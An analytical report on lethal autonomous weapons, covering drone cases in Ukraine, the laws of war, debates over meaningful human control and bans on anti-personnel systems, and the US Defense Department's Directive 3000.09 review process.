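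Even when a person chooses the target, letting a drone guide itself there can require considerable trust. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that the range at which drones can recognise a target has grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 km in combat, and to 2 km in the best conditions. At 100 km/h, a drone covers 300 metres in 11 seconds and 1 km in 36 seconds. A crew that locked on at 2 km would wait 72 seconds for the impact, long enough for its approval to go out of date.

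The same CSIS study found that autonomous navigation makes a strike three to four times as likely to succeed. A crew that hits its target with 20 drones out of 100 would hit it with 60 to 80. This large benefit helps explain why both armies want the technology, but it comes from reaching the target, so it isn't evidence that software chooses targets well.

### Russia's V2U

Ukraine's military intelligence agency said in June 2025 that the V2U, a Russian fixed-wing strike drone, could search for and select targets by itself. An analyst quoted in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia's New AI-Powered Shahed-136 Drone* described a more limited capability, comparing the V2U's machine vision to a self-guiding warhead that works in the last phase of the attack.

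The V2U drone's computer is an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a civilian module for robots and computer vision that costs a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian intelligence has also found one in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Finding the module in wreckage shows that a weapon could process images on board. To learn whether it chose its own target, investigators would need its software, its settings and its orders.

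In a July 2026 CSIS paper, Bondar and Mande judge that no one has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning complete autonomy on board the vehicle, and that Russia has come closest with the V2U. But they also call the V2U fully autonomous, and later write that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine.

These statements are compatible only if "end-to-end" sets a higher standard than full autonomy does. Bondar and Mande mean a machine that is given a goal and then plans its route, navigates without GPS, finds and identifies the target, and chooses how to strike. Level 4 requires much less, since even a landmine meets it. A V2U could therefore operate at level 4 on a route that humans had planned and still fail the CSIS test. Machines may have chosen targets even if nobody has fielded complete autonomy. But the label "fully autonomous" is not enough to establish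 that the V2U has done so, because Bondar and Mande describe no specific attack in which it chose the target.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The strike of 6 July 2026 has the best physical evidence of any case involving an armed vehicle. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) lists what Ukrainian officials and drone experts found in the wreckage and told the New York Times. The drone, a cheap winged model called the Molniya, flew in a group of about six. None of them transmitted radio signals, and they had cameras but no antennas for receiving an operator's commands. The memory of the drone's computer was unencrypted. It held pictures of the terrain, which the drone could use to stay on course, and code that showed which kinds of object the drone had learned to recognise and attack.

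It is fairly clear that the drone had no link to an operator, but less certain how it chose its target. The code shows what the software could recognise, but not what it recognised in the drone's last seconds. The investigators also work for one side in the war. Reporters saw the wreckage of two drones of this kind, and Nvidia confirmed that their photographs showed its module, but the Times article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians. Meduza adds that some of the drones failed to detonate and stayed largely intact. These are the easiest to study, but they may not be typical.

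At the petrol station, the software was probably looking for a propane tank. This resembles the missile that switches on its sensor near its target. If the recognition software worked only at the petrol station, humans had nearly chosen the target themselves. If it ran throughout the flight, the drone might have attacked a similar tank somewhere else. In either case, no operator looked at the scene before the attack, so it is reasonable to class the drone as fully autonomous, but within narrow limits.

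The Insider reports that the drone failed to get around a building near the petrol station and exploded there, before reaching the propane tanks. The three people therefore died because of a flying error, not because the software took them for a target. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, asks who intended their deaths, since the operators selected "a target category, not a victim". But the operators also selected a petrol station in a city, and much of the danger came from that decision. A remote pilot might have steered around the building, hit the tanks and killed even more people, or might have seen the civilians and turned away, which nobody was able to do with this drone.

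Bondar calls the strike the first documented case in which a Russian drone with an autonomous system killed civilians. It was part of a longer series of tests of such drones that Ukraine says Russia has been running in Zaporizhzhia since May. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, says Ukraine is running its own tests in Crimea with software that selects targets. By late August, nobody had reported deaths from those tests.

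Other developers are designing weapons to target people. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a small group of Russian freelancers who used the company's AI model Claude to write software for a swarm of explosive FPV drones. A small language model on board was meant to select targets, including a class called "person", and order the detonation without a human. The group trained the drones' image classifier on combat footage from Ukraine, sorted into "enemy" and "friendly". They tested the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto circuit boards before Anthropic banned their accounts. The company does not connect the group with the Zaporizhzhia strike and describes no use in combat, so the case is evidence of intent and of work in progress. It does not show whether the classifier could distinguish enemy soldiers from civilians.

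### What a failure rate would require

Even the well-documented cases don't provide a failure rate, because a rate requires a denominator. Patriot destroyed two friendly aircraft in 2003. Over 41,000 sorties, that is one aircraft in about 20,000 flights. But if Patriot engaged nine real missiles and the two friendly aircraft, 18% of its engagements were wrong. The first figure helps a pilot judge whether it is safe to fly. The second is closer to what a commander needs in the earlier model, but it leaves out false alarms that crews correctly ignored. If there were 50 of those, the system was wrong far more than 18% of the time, and its operators were better at catching its errors than the two deadly cases suggest.

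Defensive systems' decades in service can also be misleading evidence of their reliability. If a gun spends 10,000 hours in automatic mode with nothing in range, those hours don't test whether it can tell a missile from an airliner. Only the occasions when something approached count as trials, and navies don't publish how many there were.

The data on armed vehicles are even weaker. Even if someone established that none of the ten drones near Bakhmut had attacked anything except enemy soldiers, ten trials without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 26%. In Zaporizhzhia, one deadly mistake is known. That would be a rate of 2% if Russia had launched 50 of these drones, or 0.1% if it had launched 1,000. Any uninvestigated mistakes would raise both figures.

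A fair comparison would also need the same figures for human pilots who attack similar places under similar jamming. Without them, the cases can't show whether software chooses targets better or worse than people do. Armies could collect such figures for drones that send back video. But Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that it may be impossible to verify what a drone saw or targeted if it flew without a link, even after the strike. Commanders may therefore have the least information about how often their most autonomous weapons choose the wrong target.

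## Are there lethal decisions that should never be delegated?

Few people in this debate oppose all delegation. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the ICRC wants to ban only two categories of autonomous weapon: those whose effects an operator can't adequately predict, and those that directly target people. Better software could in principle answer the objections to delegation that are about mistakes, but other objections would apply even to a machine that never hit the wrong target.

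### Can software apply the laws of war?

Anyone who plans or launches an attack has to make three legal judgements. Distinction allows them to attack combatants and military objectives, but not civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Proportionality forbids an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Precaution requires them to do everything feasible to verify the target, reduce civilian harm and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

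In its 2025 legal paper, the ICRC argues that judging who may lawfully be attacked depends on context that nobody can reduce to a formula. If a civilian steals weapons from a military base for personal gain, the law still protects him from attack. If he steals them to help the enemy, soldiers may attack him while he does it. A camera would record the same thing in both cases. States also disagree on how to signal surrender. France and Belgium treat a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to talk. A sensor may also be unable to distinguish a soldier laying down a rifle from one about to raise it.

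The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller is more optimistic about machines, arguing in a 2023 article that identifying combatants and recognising surrender "involve little more than object recognition". *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (Schwarz and Renic, 2025) rejects this view as too narrow. Heller's view is plausible for a soldier with raised hands in good light, but not for the thief, whose motive is invisible. A human operator watching the same video couldn't see the motive either, but could ask someone, wait, or give the thief the benefit of the doubt, as the law requires. Designers could program a drone to wait or hold fire when it is unsure, which would reduce the human advantage but not eliminate it.

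Proportionality is harder for software to judge. A program can estimate how many people are within 50 metres of a tank, but the value of destroying the tank depends on the rest of the battle. Suppose a commander sends ten drones to stop a tank column from reaching a bridge, and accepts a small risk to a family in a nearby farmhouse. Twenty minutes later, retreating troops blow up the bridge. The tanks are still lawful targets, but destroying them now achieves less, and the same risk to the family may be excessive.

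Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that software doesn't have to make these judgements if a commander can make them before launch. In *Out of the Loop*, Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) answered Human Rights Watch's call for a complete ban by arguing that such weapons are not unlawful in themselves, and that their legality depends on how and where people use them. Even a weapon that can't recognise civilians may be lawful where none are present.

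### Can a commander judge every strike in advance?

The ICRC accepts this reply in part. In its view, an attack begins when a human activates the weapon, since that is the last moment at which a human can assess the attack. It concludes that the commander must be satisfied that every possible strike would be lawful, whatever triggers it, anywhere in the area and at any time while the weapon is active. The standard covers reasonably foreseeable changes, so it doesn't require certainty. A commander can meet it if the weapon will search an empty field for ten minutes, but can hardly do so if it will search a suburb for six hours.

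The kind of target also matters. Tanks, warships and military radars are military objectives "by nature", and will almost certainly still be so when the weapon reaches them. A civilian bus that carries soldiers to the front is a military objective only while it is used that way. If a commander launches a weapon at 9:00 to attack such buses, the bus it hits at 9:40 may be full of civilians again.

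The duty to call off an unlawful attack is a more serious obstacle, because nobody can stop the weapon after losing contact with it. Gunners can't recall a shell either, but it lands within a minute or two, while a loitering munition may search for an hour. The ICRC argues that the limits of the weapon an army chose don't excuse it from this duty. If the crew could feasibly have used another weapon that let them intervene to reduce civilian harm, the law may have required them to use it.

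The same duty to minimise harm could one day favour delegation, if an autonomous weapon harmed fewer civilians than any remotely controlled one available. The legal argument therefore supports tight limits on where and for how long autonomous weapons operate, but not a ban on all of them. It also rules out weapons whose behaviour their users can't predict. The ICRC compares using such a weapon to "blind firing", and thinks that some machine-learning weapons and complex swarms would be unlawful for this reason in any setting.

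### Would anyone be to blame?

In "Killer Robots" (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly tried to surrender. He argued that neither the designers, the commander nor the machine could fairly be held responsible. The designers may have warned that the system could choose the wrong targets, and a machine that learns from experience will do things they could not predict. The commander gave the orders, but these don't fully determine what such a machine does. The machine made the choice, but it can't suffer, so nobody can meaningfully punish it. Sparrow held that a just war requires someone who can fairly answer for each death, and he concluded that armies should not use such machines.

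The usual reply is that people are responsible for the risks they knowingly take. A commander who sends a drone to hunt for targets over a crowded market is to blame for the deaths, even if nobody could have predicted which stall it would hit. A designer who hides a failed test shares the blame. Sparrow anticipated this reply and compared the commander to an officer who fires artillery knowing that shells sometimes miss. He thought the comparison became less convincing the more the result depended on the machine's own choices.

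The ICRC's legal argument closes much of this responsibility gap. A commander who could foresee what the weapon might do is responsible for the outcome, and one who could not was wrong to launch it. Sparrow's argument is also about machines that form their own reasons for acting, so it barely applies to a drone that follows a fixed target profile. In the Zaporizhzhia strike, for example, people chose to send explosives to a petrol station in a city.

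Rare errors will still occur even when everyone has taken proper care. Nobody is guilty of such an error, just as nobody may be guilty when a well-maintained missile malfunctions and falls on a house. Some people can accept this as an accident of war, but it is harder to accept if the machine attacked the house because it had classified the family inside as fighters.

Responsibility is also hard to assign in practice, because an error may involve the people who labelled the training images, the testers, the ministry and the commander, each with a small share of the blame. Criminal law is poorly suited to this because it usually depends on one person's intent or knowledge. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that international law governs human decisions and fails to cover killing without human intervention. According to Hughes (2020), in *Law, life, death, responsibility, and control*, autonomous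 weapons act as both weapons and fighters, but humans wrote the rules on both for other humans to follow. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, warn of a "moral buffer" that reduces people's responsibility for what the machine does.

Attacks by humans often go unpunished too. In 2015, an American aircraft destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 of its members but brought no criminal charges. This weakens the claim that human control guarantees accountability, but investigators could at least question the crew about what they had seen and believed. After an attack by an autonomous weapon, investigators would depend on logs, which may have been destroyed with the weapon.

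### Does it matter to the victim?

The argument from dignity applies even if machines make no mistakes. Christof Heyns, who reported to the United Nations on unlawful killings, argued that a person's right to life includes the right to have another human consider whether to kill them. A machine can match someone to a profile, but it can't understand what a death means or decide to show mercy. In 2012, Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, compared killing in war with a criminal trial. He argued that people would object to a machine passing sentence even if its verdicts were accurate, because justice requires a human to weigh the case.

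Similar worries exist within armed forces. War Room (2025), the US Army War College's online journal, describes an intuition that something is wrong when killing takes only "a target list and an on-off switch". An ICRC expert cited in JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) objects that autonomous weapons reduce human life to data and machine operations.

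But people who control an attack often don't consider their victims as individuals either. Nobody considers each soldier individually when shelling a trench. In Heller's example of "reconnaissance by fire", soldiers shoot at a place where enemies may be hiding without knowing who is there. Bell (2025) discusses "signature" drone strikes, in which attackers targeted people because of their patterns of behaviour, often without knowing their names.

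Schwarz and Renic answer that soldiers who fire blindly still understand what it means to kill someone, and a machine does not. But the commander who launches the machine understands this too. The difference is therefore whether a human could still stop the attack after seeing the person. A sniper can hold fire after noticing that a target looks 14, but gunners shelling a distant trench cannot. Applied consistently, the dignity argument would also be a reason against using some artillery.

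Heller also objects that the dignity argument could lead to more deaths. Suppose human crews wrongly kill 20 civilians in every 1,000 attacks and machines would wrongly kill 10. Insisting on human crews would mean ten more deaths for every 1,000 attacks, and the victims' families might take little comfort in knowing that a person had made the mistake. Supporters of the argument can accept those deaths, as most people accept that a fair trial sometimes frees a murderer, or they can treat dignity as one consideration among several. Test results can't refute the argument, because it is about what people owe one another, but the number of lives at stake affects how much weight it deserves.

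### The case for letting machines decide

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that machines could break the laws of war less often than soldiers. A robot doesn't need to shoot first to save itself, and it doesn't get angry, as soldiers can when a friend dies. Arkin cites a 2006 US Army survey in which about a tenth of soldiers and marines in Iraq reported mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property. He also thinks a machine could avoid "scenario fulfilment", the tendency to interpret new information to fit existing expectations. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. They believed a fighter was descending towards them, although their Aegis system correctly showed the aircraft climbing.

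The human record is bad enough that critics can't assume a person would do better. But Arkin's claim is about what machines could do, and no published combat data show that any existing weapon does it. Schwarz and Renic argue that flawed humans must be compared with autonomous weapons as they really operate, with poor data and pressure to attack quickly, not with an imaginary perfect machine. An August 2026 ICRC paper adds that today's most technologically sophisticated wars have brought widespread devastation instead of better outcomes for civilians. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because those wars also reflect decisions about which targets to attack and how much civilian harm to tolerate.

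Machines would also remove a safeguard, because some soldiers refuse to carry out a massacre, while a machine attacks whatever its settings allow. *Crimes of Dispassion* (Renic and Schwarz, 2023) points out that some of history's worst violence, including genocide, was systematic. A weapon without emotions could make such organised crimes easier, even if it prevents crimes of rage.

Speed is another argument for delegation. In *Trust in the Machine*, Montgomery (2019), a US Navy commander, criticises American policymakers for assuming that officers will have time to exercise judgement. Montgomery imagines a destroyer near a disputed reef in the South China Sea whose crew has set Aegis to require permission before it fires. Supersonic missiles hit the ship within seconds. The story is fictional, but the missile flight time calculated earlier shows that the problem is real. The crew also had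 a reason to require permission, because an accidental shot there could, as Montgomery notes, look like an attack on China. Speed therefore justifies delegation when firing too late is more dangerous than firing by mistake, as is usually the case once missiles are on their way.

Delegation may also protect an army's own troops. But both autonomous and remotely controlled robots can save a soldier's life by entering a building first, so full autonomy adds only the protection that remote control can't provide. This added protection is greatest where jamming cuts the control link or where remote pilots have to work close to the front. Even then, an army may not protect its soldiers by ignoring feasible precautions for civilians.

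### An officer who shot the wrong people

Ray Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in August 2009. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), he describes a firefight in the mountains of Khowst. Twenty hours into it, intercepted radio messages indicated that enemy fighters were tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported seeing enemy movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they wounded two fellow Rangers. One had a gunshot wound, and a ricochet nearly blinded the other. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

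Ramos concludes that machines should inform lethal decisions in ground combat but not make them. He argues that a soldier can infer intent, while software only compares patterns of pixels. For example, a child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work in uncluttered settings, such as at high altitude or on the open ocean.

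His story is better evidence of human error than of human judgement. The reports all agreed, but they may not have been independent, because men who have heard that the enemy is near are more likely to see an enemy. This resembles Arkin's scenario fulfilment. Ramos himself says AI that combined the sensor data and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. But a machine with authority to fire might have made the same mistake if it had relied on the same reports. A single incident can't show whether people or machines would err more often.

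The account does support the arrangement Ramos recommends, in which software challenges a human decision before anyone fires. A map showing the positions of friendly troops might have made him hesitate. The account also illustrates what people value in human responsibility. Ramos could explain what he had believed and accept blame at once, which no weapon can do, but this didn't make the wounded Rangers any safer.

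### Missiles, tanks and people

Greater reliability would weaken some of these objections much more than others, and their force also depends on the target.

| Objection | Would a very reliable machine answer it? | Incoming missile | Tank in open desert | Person in a town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It can't tell lawful targets from others | Mostly, if it also recognised surrender | Weak | Fairly weak | Strong |
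| It can't judge proportionality | No, if the value of the attack changes | Weak | Fairly weak | Strong |
| Nobody can call off the attack | Partly, because fewer attacks would need stopping | Weak | Moderate | Strong |
| Nobody is responsible | Partly, because fewer errors would need explaining | Weak | Moderate | Strong |
| It violates the target's dignity | No | None, as nobody is aboard | Disputed | Strong |

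The decision to shoot down an incoming missile is the easiest to delegate. The missile is a military objective by nature, it carries nobody, and the crew may have only seconds to respond. The ICRC notes that ships' missile defences generally operate in controlled environments against clearly defined objects. The main danger is that the system mistakes an aircraft for a missile, as Patriot did in 2003. More autonomy can therefore be justified on a ship alone at sea than on one beneath a busy air route.

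A tank in open desert is also a military objective by nature, and the commander may have good reason to expect no civilians nearby. Limiting the drone to a short search of a small area could meet the legal objections. However, the crew may have abandoned the tank or be climbing out to surrender, and a drone that recognises only the tank's shape will miss this. The decision is usually less urgent than for a ship under attack, so the best argument for full autonomy is that the enemy may jam the link between the drone and its operator.

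The dignity argument does not easily explain rules that allow autonomous attacks on tanks but not on people. A drone that destroys a tank also kills the crew, and if killing by machine violates human dignity, it is hard to see why being inside a tank should change that. Such rules make more sense as a way to reduce unlawful attacks, because tanks are easier to recognise than people and less likely to stop being lawful targets.

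Every objection to delegation applies when the target is a person in a town. Fighters and civilians may wear similar clothes, a lawful target can surrender within a second, and a blast may hurt people behind a wall. If few of the people there are fighters, even an accurate detector will often flag civilians. The case for delegation is strongest when a gunman is already shooting at troops, because a machine could fire back sooner than a soldier. But a soldier can usually take cover while deciding, and the machine might also shoot a shopkeeper who runs out of the building next door.

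On current evidence, armies should not delegate the decision to attack a person in a town, because no commander can judge every such strike in advance. If machines became far better than soldiers at recognising civilians and people who are surrendering, the case for a permanent ban on delegating this decision would depend mainly on dignity, accountability and the risk of misuse.

### What makes human control meaningful?

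Many people who want limits on delegation demand "meaningful human control". The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase to the debate in 2013 to exclude cases in which a person is present but has no real influence. Schwarz and Renic cite a targeting system whose users could approve as many as 80 targets in an hour. At that rate of one every 45 seconds, a person still approves each attack but may not have much control over it.

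The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more exact definition in 2018, with two conditions. The first, "tracking", requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If a careful commander would call off an attack because a school bus had stopped beside the tank, the drone must do the same. The second, "tracing", requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for its effects.

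The definition doesn't require a human to approve each shot. An operator who approves a label without understanding how the software produced it may fail the tracing condition. A missile defence in automatic mode could meet both conditions if it ignores airliners and its commander understands its limits. The ten quadcopters near Bakhmut would probably fail the tracking condition, because they reportedly attacked everything they detected.

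Meaningful human control therefore differs from human approval or human veto, although people often use the term to mean one of these. This makes the concept more useful to designers but harder to turn into a rule, because its two conditions don't specify how many relevant facts a drone must respond to or how well its commander must understand it. A manufacturer could also claim that its software tracks human reasons so well that nobody needs to watch it, which is the opposite of what most campaigners want.

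### The case for banning anti-personnel weapons

A simpler approach is to forbid autonomous weapons that target people. Article 36 made this case in *Targeting people* (2019), when concern about algorithmic bias was growing. A biased classifier might mistake men in one kind of traditional dress for fighters more often than other men. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, 3 December 2026) called for a fresh look at a specific ban, on the principle that machines should not decide who lives or dies.

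The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives more detailed reasons. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks on civilians or on wounded or surrendering soldiers. Police forces might also acquire them, although human rights law allows lethal force only as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals could buy or modify them. Owuamanam (2026), in *The machines must not choose who dies*, warns that the worst harm will come to people who cannot make such weapons or defend themselves against them.

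The ICRC proposes banning any autonomous weapon that is triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. It would also restrict other autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature. Under these rules, a drone could hunt for tanks but not for soldiers or the civilian lorries they use. States have not agreed to negotiate such rules, and the ICRC regretted that a conference in November 2026 produced no clear and immediate mandate to negotiate them.

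Supporters point to two precedents. States banned anti-personnel mines after long experience of the harm they do to civilians, while still allowing mines designed for vehicles. They banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before these were widely used. The ICRC argued in 2025 that a ban would be most effective before anyone developed anti-personnel autonomous weapons, but the reported test near Bakhmut suggests that such weapons may already exist.

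Soldiers can still surrender or lie wounded in the soldier-only places that opponents of a ban can cite, such as a trench in an evacuated zone. A weapon that attacks everyone there would endanger them, and no weapon can yet reliably recognise them. Opponents can also object that a permanent ban would exclude machines that might one day spare more lives, but this is a stronger argument for reviewing a ban after some years than for having none.

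Verification would be difficult because the same drone may be lawful with one list of targets and unlawful with another. An inspector could confirm that a mine explodes when stepped on, but couldn't tell from the outside whether the class "person" had been added to a drone's software. Inspectors would need access to the code, and even then an army could load a different version before an attack.

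## What may software decide under national rules?

Because the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people is not law, each country mostly decides for itself, within the laws of war, what its armed forces may hand over to software. The United States was the first to publish a detailed policy, in 2012, according to Human Rights Watch (2023), an advocacy group that wants a treaty to restrict such weapons. The latest public version is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It binds the armed forces but not the CIA or the police. It is a policy, not a statute, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

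### No ban, and no human in the loop

The central requirement of Directive 3000.09 is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this means human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, not manual control of it. The directive does not ban any kind of autonomous weapon or require a human to approve each attack. A commander who studies a valley and then sends a drone to hunt tanks there for 20 minutes may have exercised enough judgement, even though nobody sees a tank before the drone hits it.

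Even American officials have misstated US policy on autonomous weapons. In February 2021, Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said that existing policy required a human to authorise an engagement at some point. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* called him "simply wrong". NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon official who claimed in June 2026 that under the directive a human operator has "always been in the loop". The directive contains no such rule, and the claim isn't true of all weapons in service either, since Patriot can fire by itself in automatic mode.

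The directive does not define "appropriate". A US government paper from 2018, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, calls the word flexible because the right amount of human judgement differs between weapons, settings and even functions of the same weapon. Human Rights Watch objects that the directive leaves unclear both what level is appropriate and who decides. No single level would suit both a ship with seconds to respond and a drone crew with 20 minutes, but without any minimum, a reviewer could accept a token check.

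Some other requirements are more concrete. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from an operator. The directive's 2012 version limited only the time. In *NOTEWORTHY*, Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted that version, takes the change to mean that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. But the directive sets no maximum time or area, so even a week-long search of a whole province could comply if the commander intended it and it was lawful.

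The control screen must also show clearly which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take. Such a display might have helped the Patriot officer in 2003 who did not realise that readying the launchers would make the battery fire.

The 2012 version of the directive required tests and training that would "ensure" a weapon worked as expected. The 2023 version requires them to provide "sufficient confidence", which Scharre and Human Rights Watch both consider weaker. The new wording is also more realistic, because tests can't rule out every failure. However, the directive gives no error rate that would count as sufficient. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing how minimum thresholds for risk and reliability are set.

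The 2023 definition of an "unintended engagement" includes unacceptable levels of collateral damage. Human Rights Watch also argues that the definition covers only attacks on the wrong target. This seems mistaken, because the group quotes the definition without its final part, which covers collateral damage.

### Which weapons need senior approval?

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development, which for most projects begins after a review of the preliminary design. It needs approval again before the military fields it for operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest US military officer, take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first review, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for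 the second.

At the first review, the officials mainly check the design and the plans. They consider the weapon's limits on time and area, its protection against tampering, the risk to people and objects that are not targets, and the developers' test plans. A preliminary legal review must be complete. At the second review, they check test results from realistic conditions, the operators' training, the full legal review and the plans for detecting changes that could cause failures. Tests must also have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

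Four groups of weapons are exempt from senior review:

| Exempt weapons | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons | They have no mode in which they are meant to select targets by themselves |
| Defences for staffed bases and crewed vehicles | An operator supervises, the targets are objects, and the attack is urgent or large enough to overwhelm the defence |
| Defences for uncrewed vehicles on operations | An operator supervises, and the targets are objects |
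| Non-lethal, non-kinetic weapons, such as some jammers | The targets are objects |

Exempt weapons must still go through ordinary procurement approval, testing and legal review. No exemption covers autonomous weapons that select people as targets, but the three officials can approve such weapons. Their power to do so is the main difference between the American policy and the ICRC's proposal.

Scharre points out that the 2023 version widened the exemptions. Under the 2012 version, an autonomous defensive gun was exempt only if people were present and could shut it down by hand. The Pentagon can now put a supervised system like Aegis on an uncrewed ship without special approval. This change removes one of the safeguards that made the older defences easier to trust. Scharre also notes that the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles does not require the attack to be urgent.

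Overall, outside experts told Breaking Defense that the revision mainly made the process clearer and imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

### Two vehicles in the review process

The Department of Defense's 2023 directive includes a flowchart showing which weapons need senior review. Two imaginary vehicles help show how it works. The first is an uncrewed patrol boat with a gun that fires by itself at drones and boats attacking the patrol boat, while a sailor on shore watches and can stop the gun. The second is a loitering munition that searches a 5 km by 5 km area for tanks for up to 40 minutes. It needs an operator's approval to attack while the radio link works, but chooses and attacks a tank by itself if jamming cuts the link.

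| Question | Patrol boat | Loitering munition |
|---|---|---|
| Is it already covered by an earlier approval, or meant only for semi-autonomous use? | No | No, it is meant to attack alone when jammed |
| Is it a supervised defence of staffed bases or crewed vehicles against urgent or overwhelming attacks by objects? | No, nobody is aboard | No, it is for offensive use |
| Is it a supervised defence of uncrewed vehicles against objects? | Yes | No |
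| Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects? | No | No |
| Senior review? | Not needed | Needed |

A weapon needs to meet only one exemption to avoid senior review. The patrol boat is exempt because it defends itself, under supervision, against objects, though those objects may have people in them. Scharre counts vehicles and aircraft as objects, so a speedboat with a crew of six would probably be one too. The gun could then kill all six without a senior official having reviewed it under the directive. If the navy wants the gun to keep firing after the sailor loses contact, the boat no longer fits the exemption for supervised weapons and needs senior review.

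The loitering munition needs both reviews. Suppose it passes them, and a year later the army wants it to attack supply lorries as well as tanks. If the new target set differs substantially from the approved one, the munition needs both reviews again. A small update that helps it recognise tanks probably would not count as a substantial difference.

The manufacturer could also avoid senior review by changing what the munition does when jammed. If the munition returned to its crew instead of searching for targets on its own, it would be semi-autonomous and exempt, even with the same airframe, camera and recognition software. Commanders could not then restore the old behaviour without senior approval.

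### The missing rule on lost links

Under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), if a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle lost communications, it could attack only targets that an authorised operator had already selected. For example, it could still finish an attack on a tank that the operator had approved before the link was lost.

The 2023 version dropped this rule, but its definitions have a similar effect. A drone that is meant to choose new targets after losing its link has an autonomous mode, so it can't count as purely semi-autonomous and normally needs senior review. The new version also lists jamming and degraded communications among the possible causes of the failures that designers must minimise.

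The old rule was still useful, because engineers knew from it exactly what a semi-autonomous drone must not do. The 2023 definition depends on how a weapon is "intended" to work. If a drone loses an approved lorry and locks on to a different one, its manufacturer could call this a malfunction rather than an autonomous mode. The directive's testing requirements would still apply, but an explicit rule would give testers a clearer standard.

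### Waivers and secrecy

The deputy defense secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Scharre points out that the 2012 version named the three reviewing officials jointly as those who could request a waiver, whereas now any one of four officials can. The 2012 version also said that a waiver could not remove the legal review. The 2023 clause has no such exception, but another part of the directive requires the armed services to have legal reviews carried out. A waiver therefore probably leaves that duty in place, though this is less clear than before.

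Section 1061 of the U.S. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* requires the defense secretary to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any waiver. The notice must describe the weapon, explain the reasons for the waiver and state how long it should last. This makes it harder to use waivers routinely without Congress knowing, but Congress gets no chance to object in advance, and a weapon could be in combat for a month before the committees hear about it.

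The public knows very little about how the reviews work in practice. In 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo one. In January 2023, an official refused to tell campaigners whether this had changed, according to Human Rights Watch. DefenseScoop (2023) found that officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons. If few weapons have gone through senior review, the reason may be that the United States has built few that need it, or that the exemptions cover most of them. Without this information, outsiders can't judge how strict the process is. Congress can judge better, because the Pentagon must send it a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons through 2029.

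### "Any lawful use" and the dispute with Anthropic

In January 2026, a memorandum from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth encouraged the armed forces to become "AI-first", NOTUS reports. On 9 January, he also ordered the department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. According to Liang, this order implied that the department would reassess its earlier restraints. Since American law and policy don't forbid autonomous weapons as such, "any lawful use" could include putting a model inside one.

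In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded AI contracts worth up to $200 million each to four companies, including Anthropic. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Anthropic was later reportedly willing to change its usage policies for the Pentagon, but not to let its model Claude be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that autonomous weapons might be critical for national defence, but considered the most advanced AI models too unreliable to power them.

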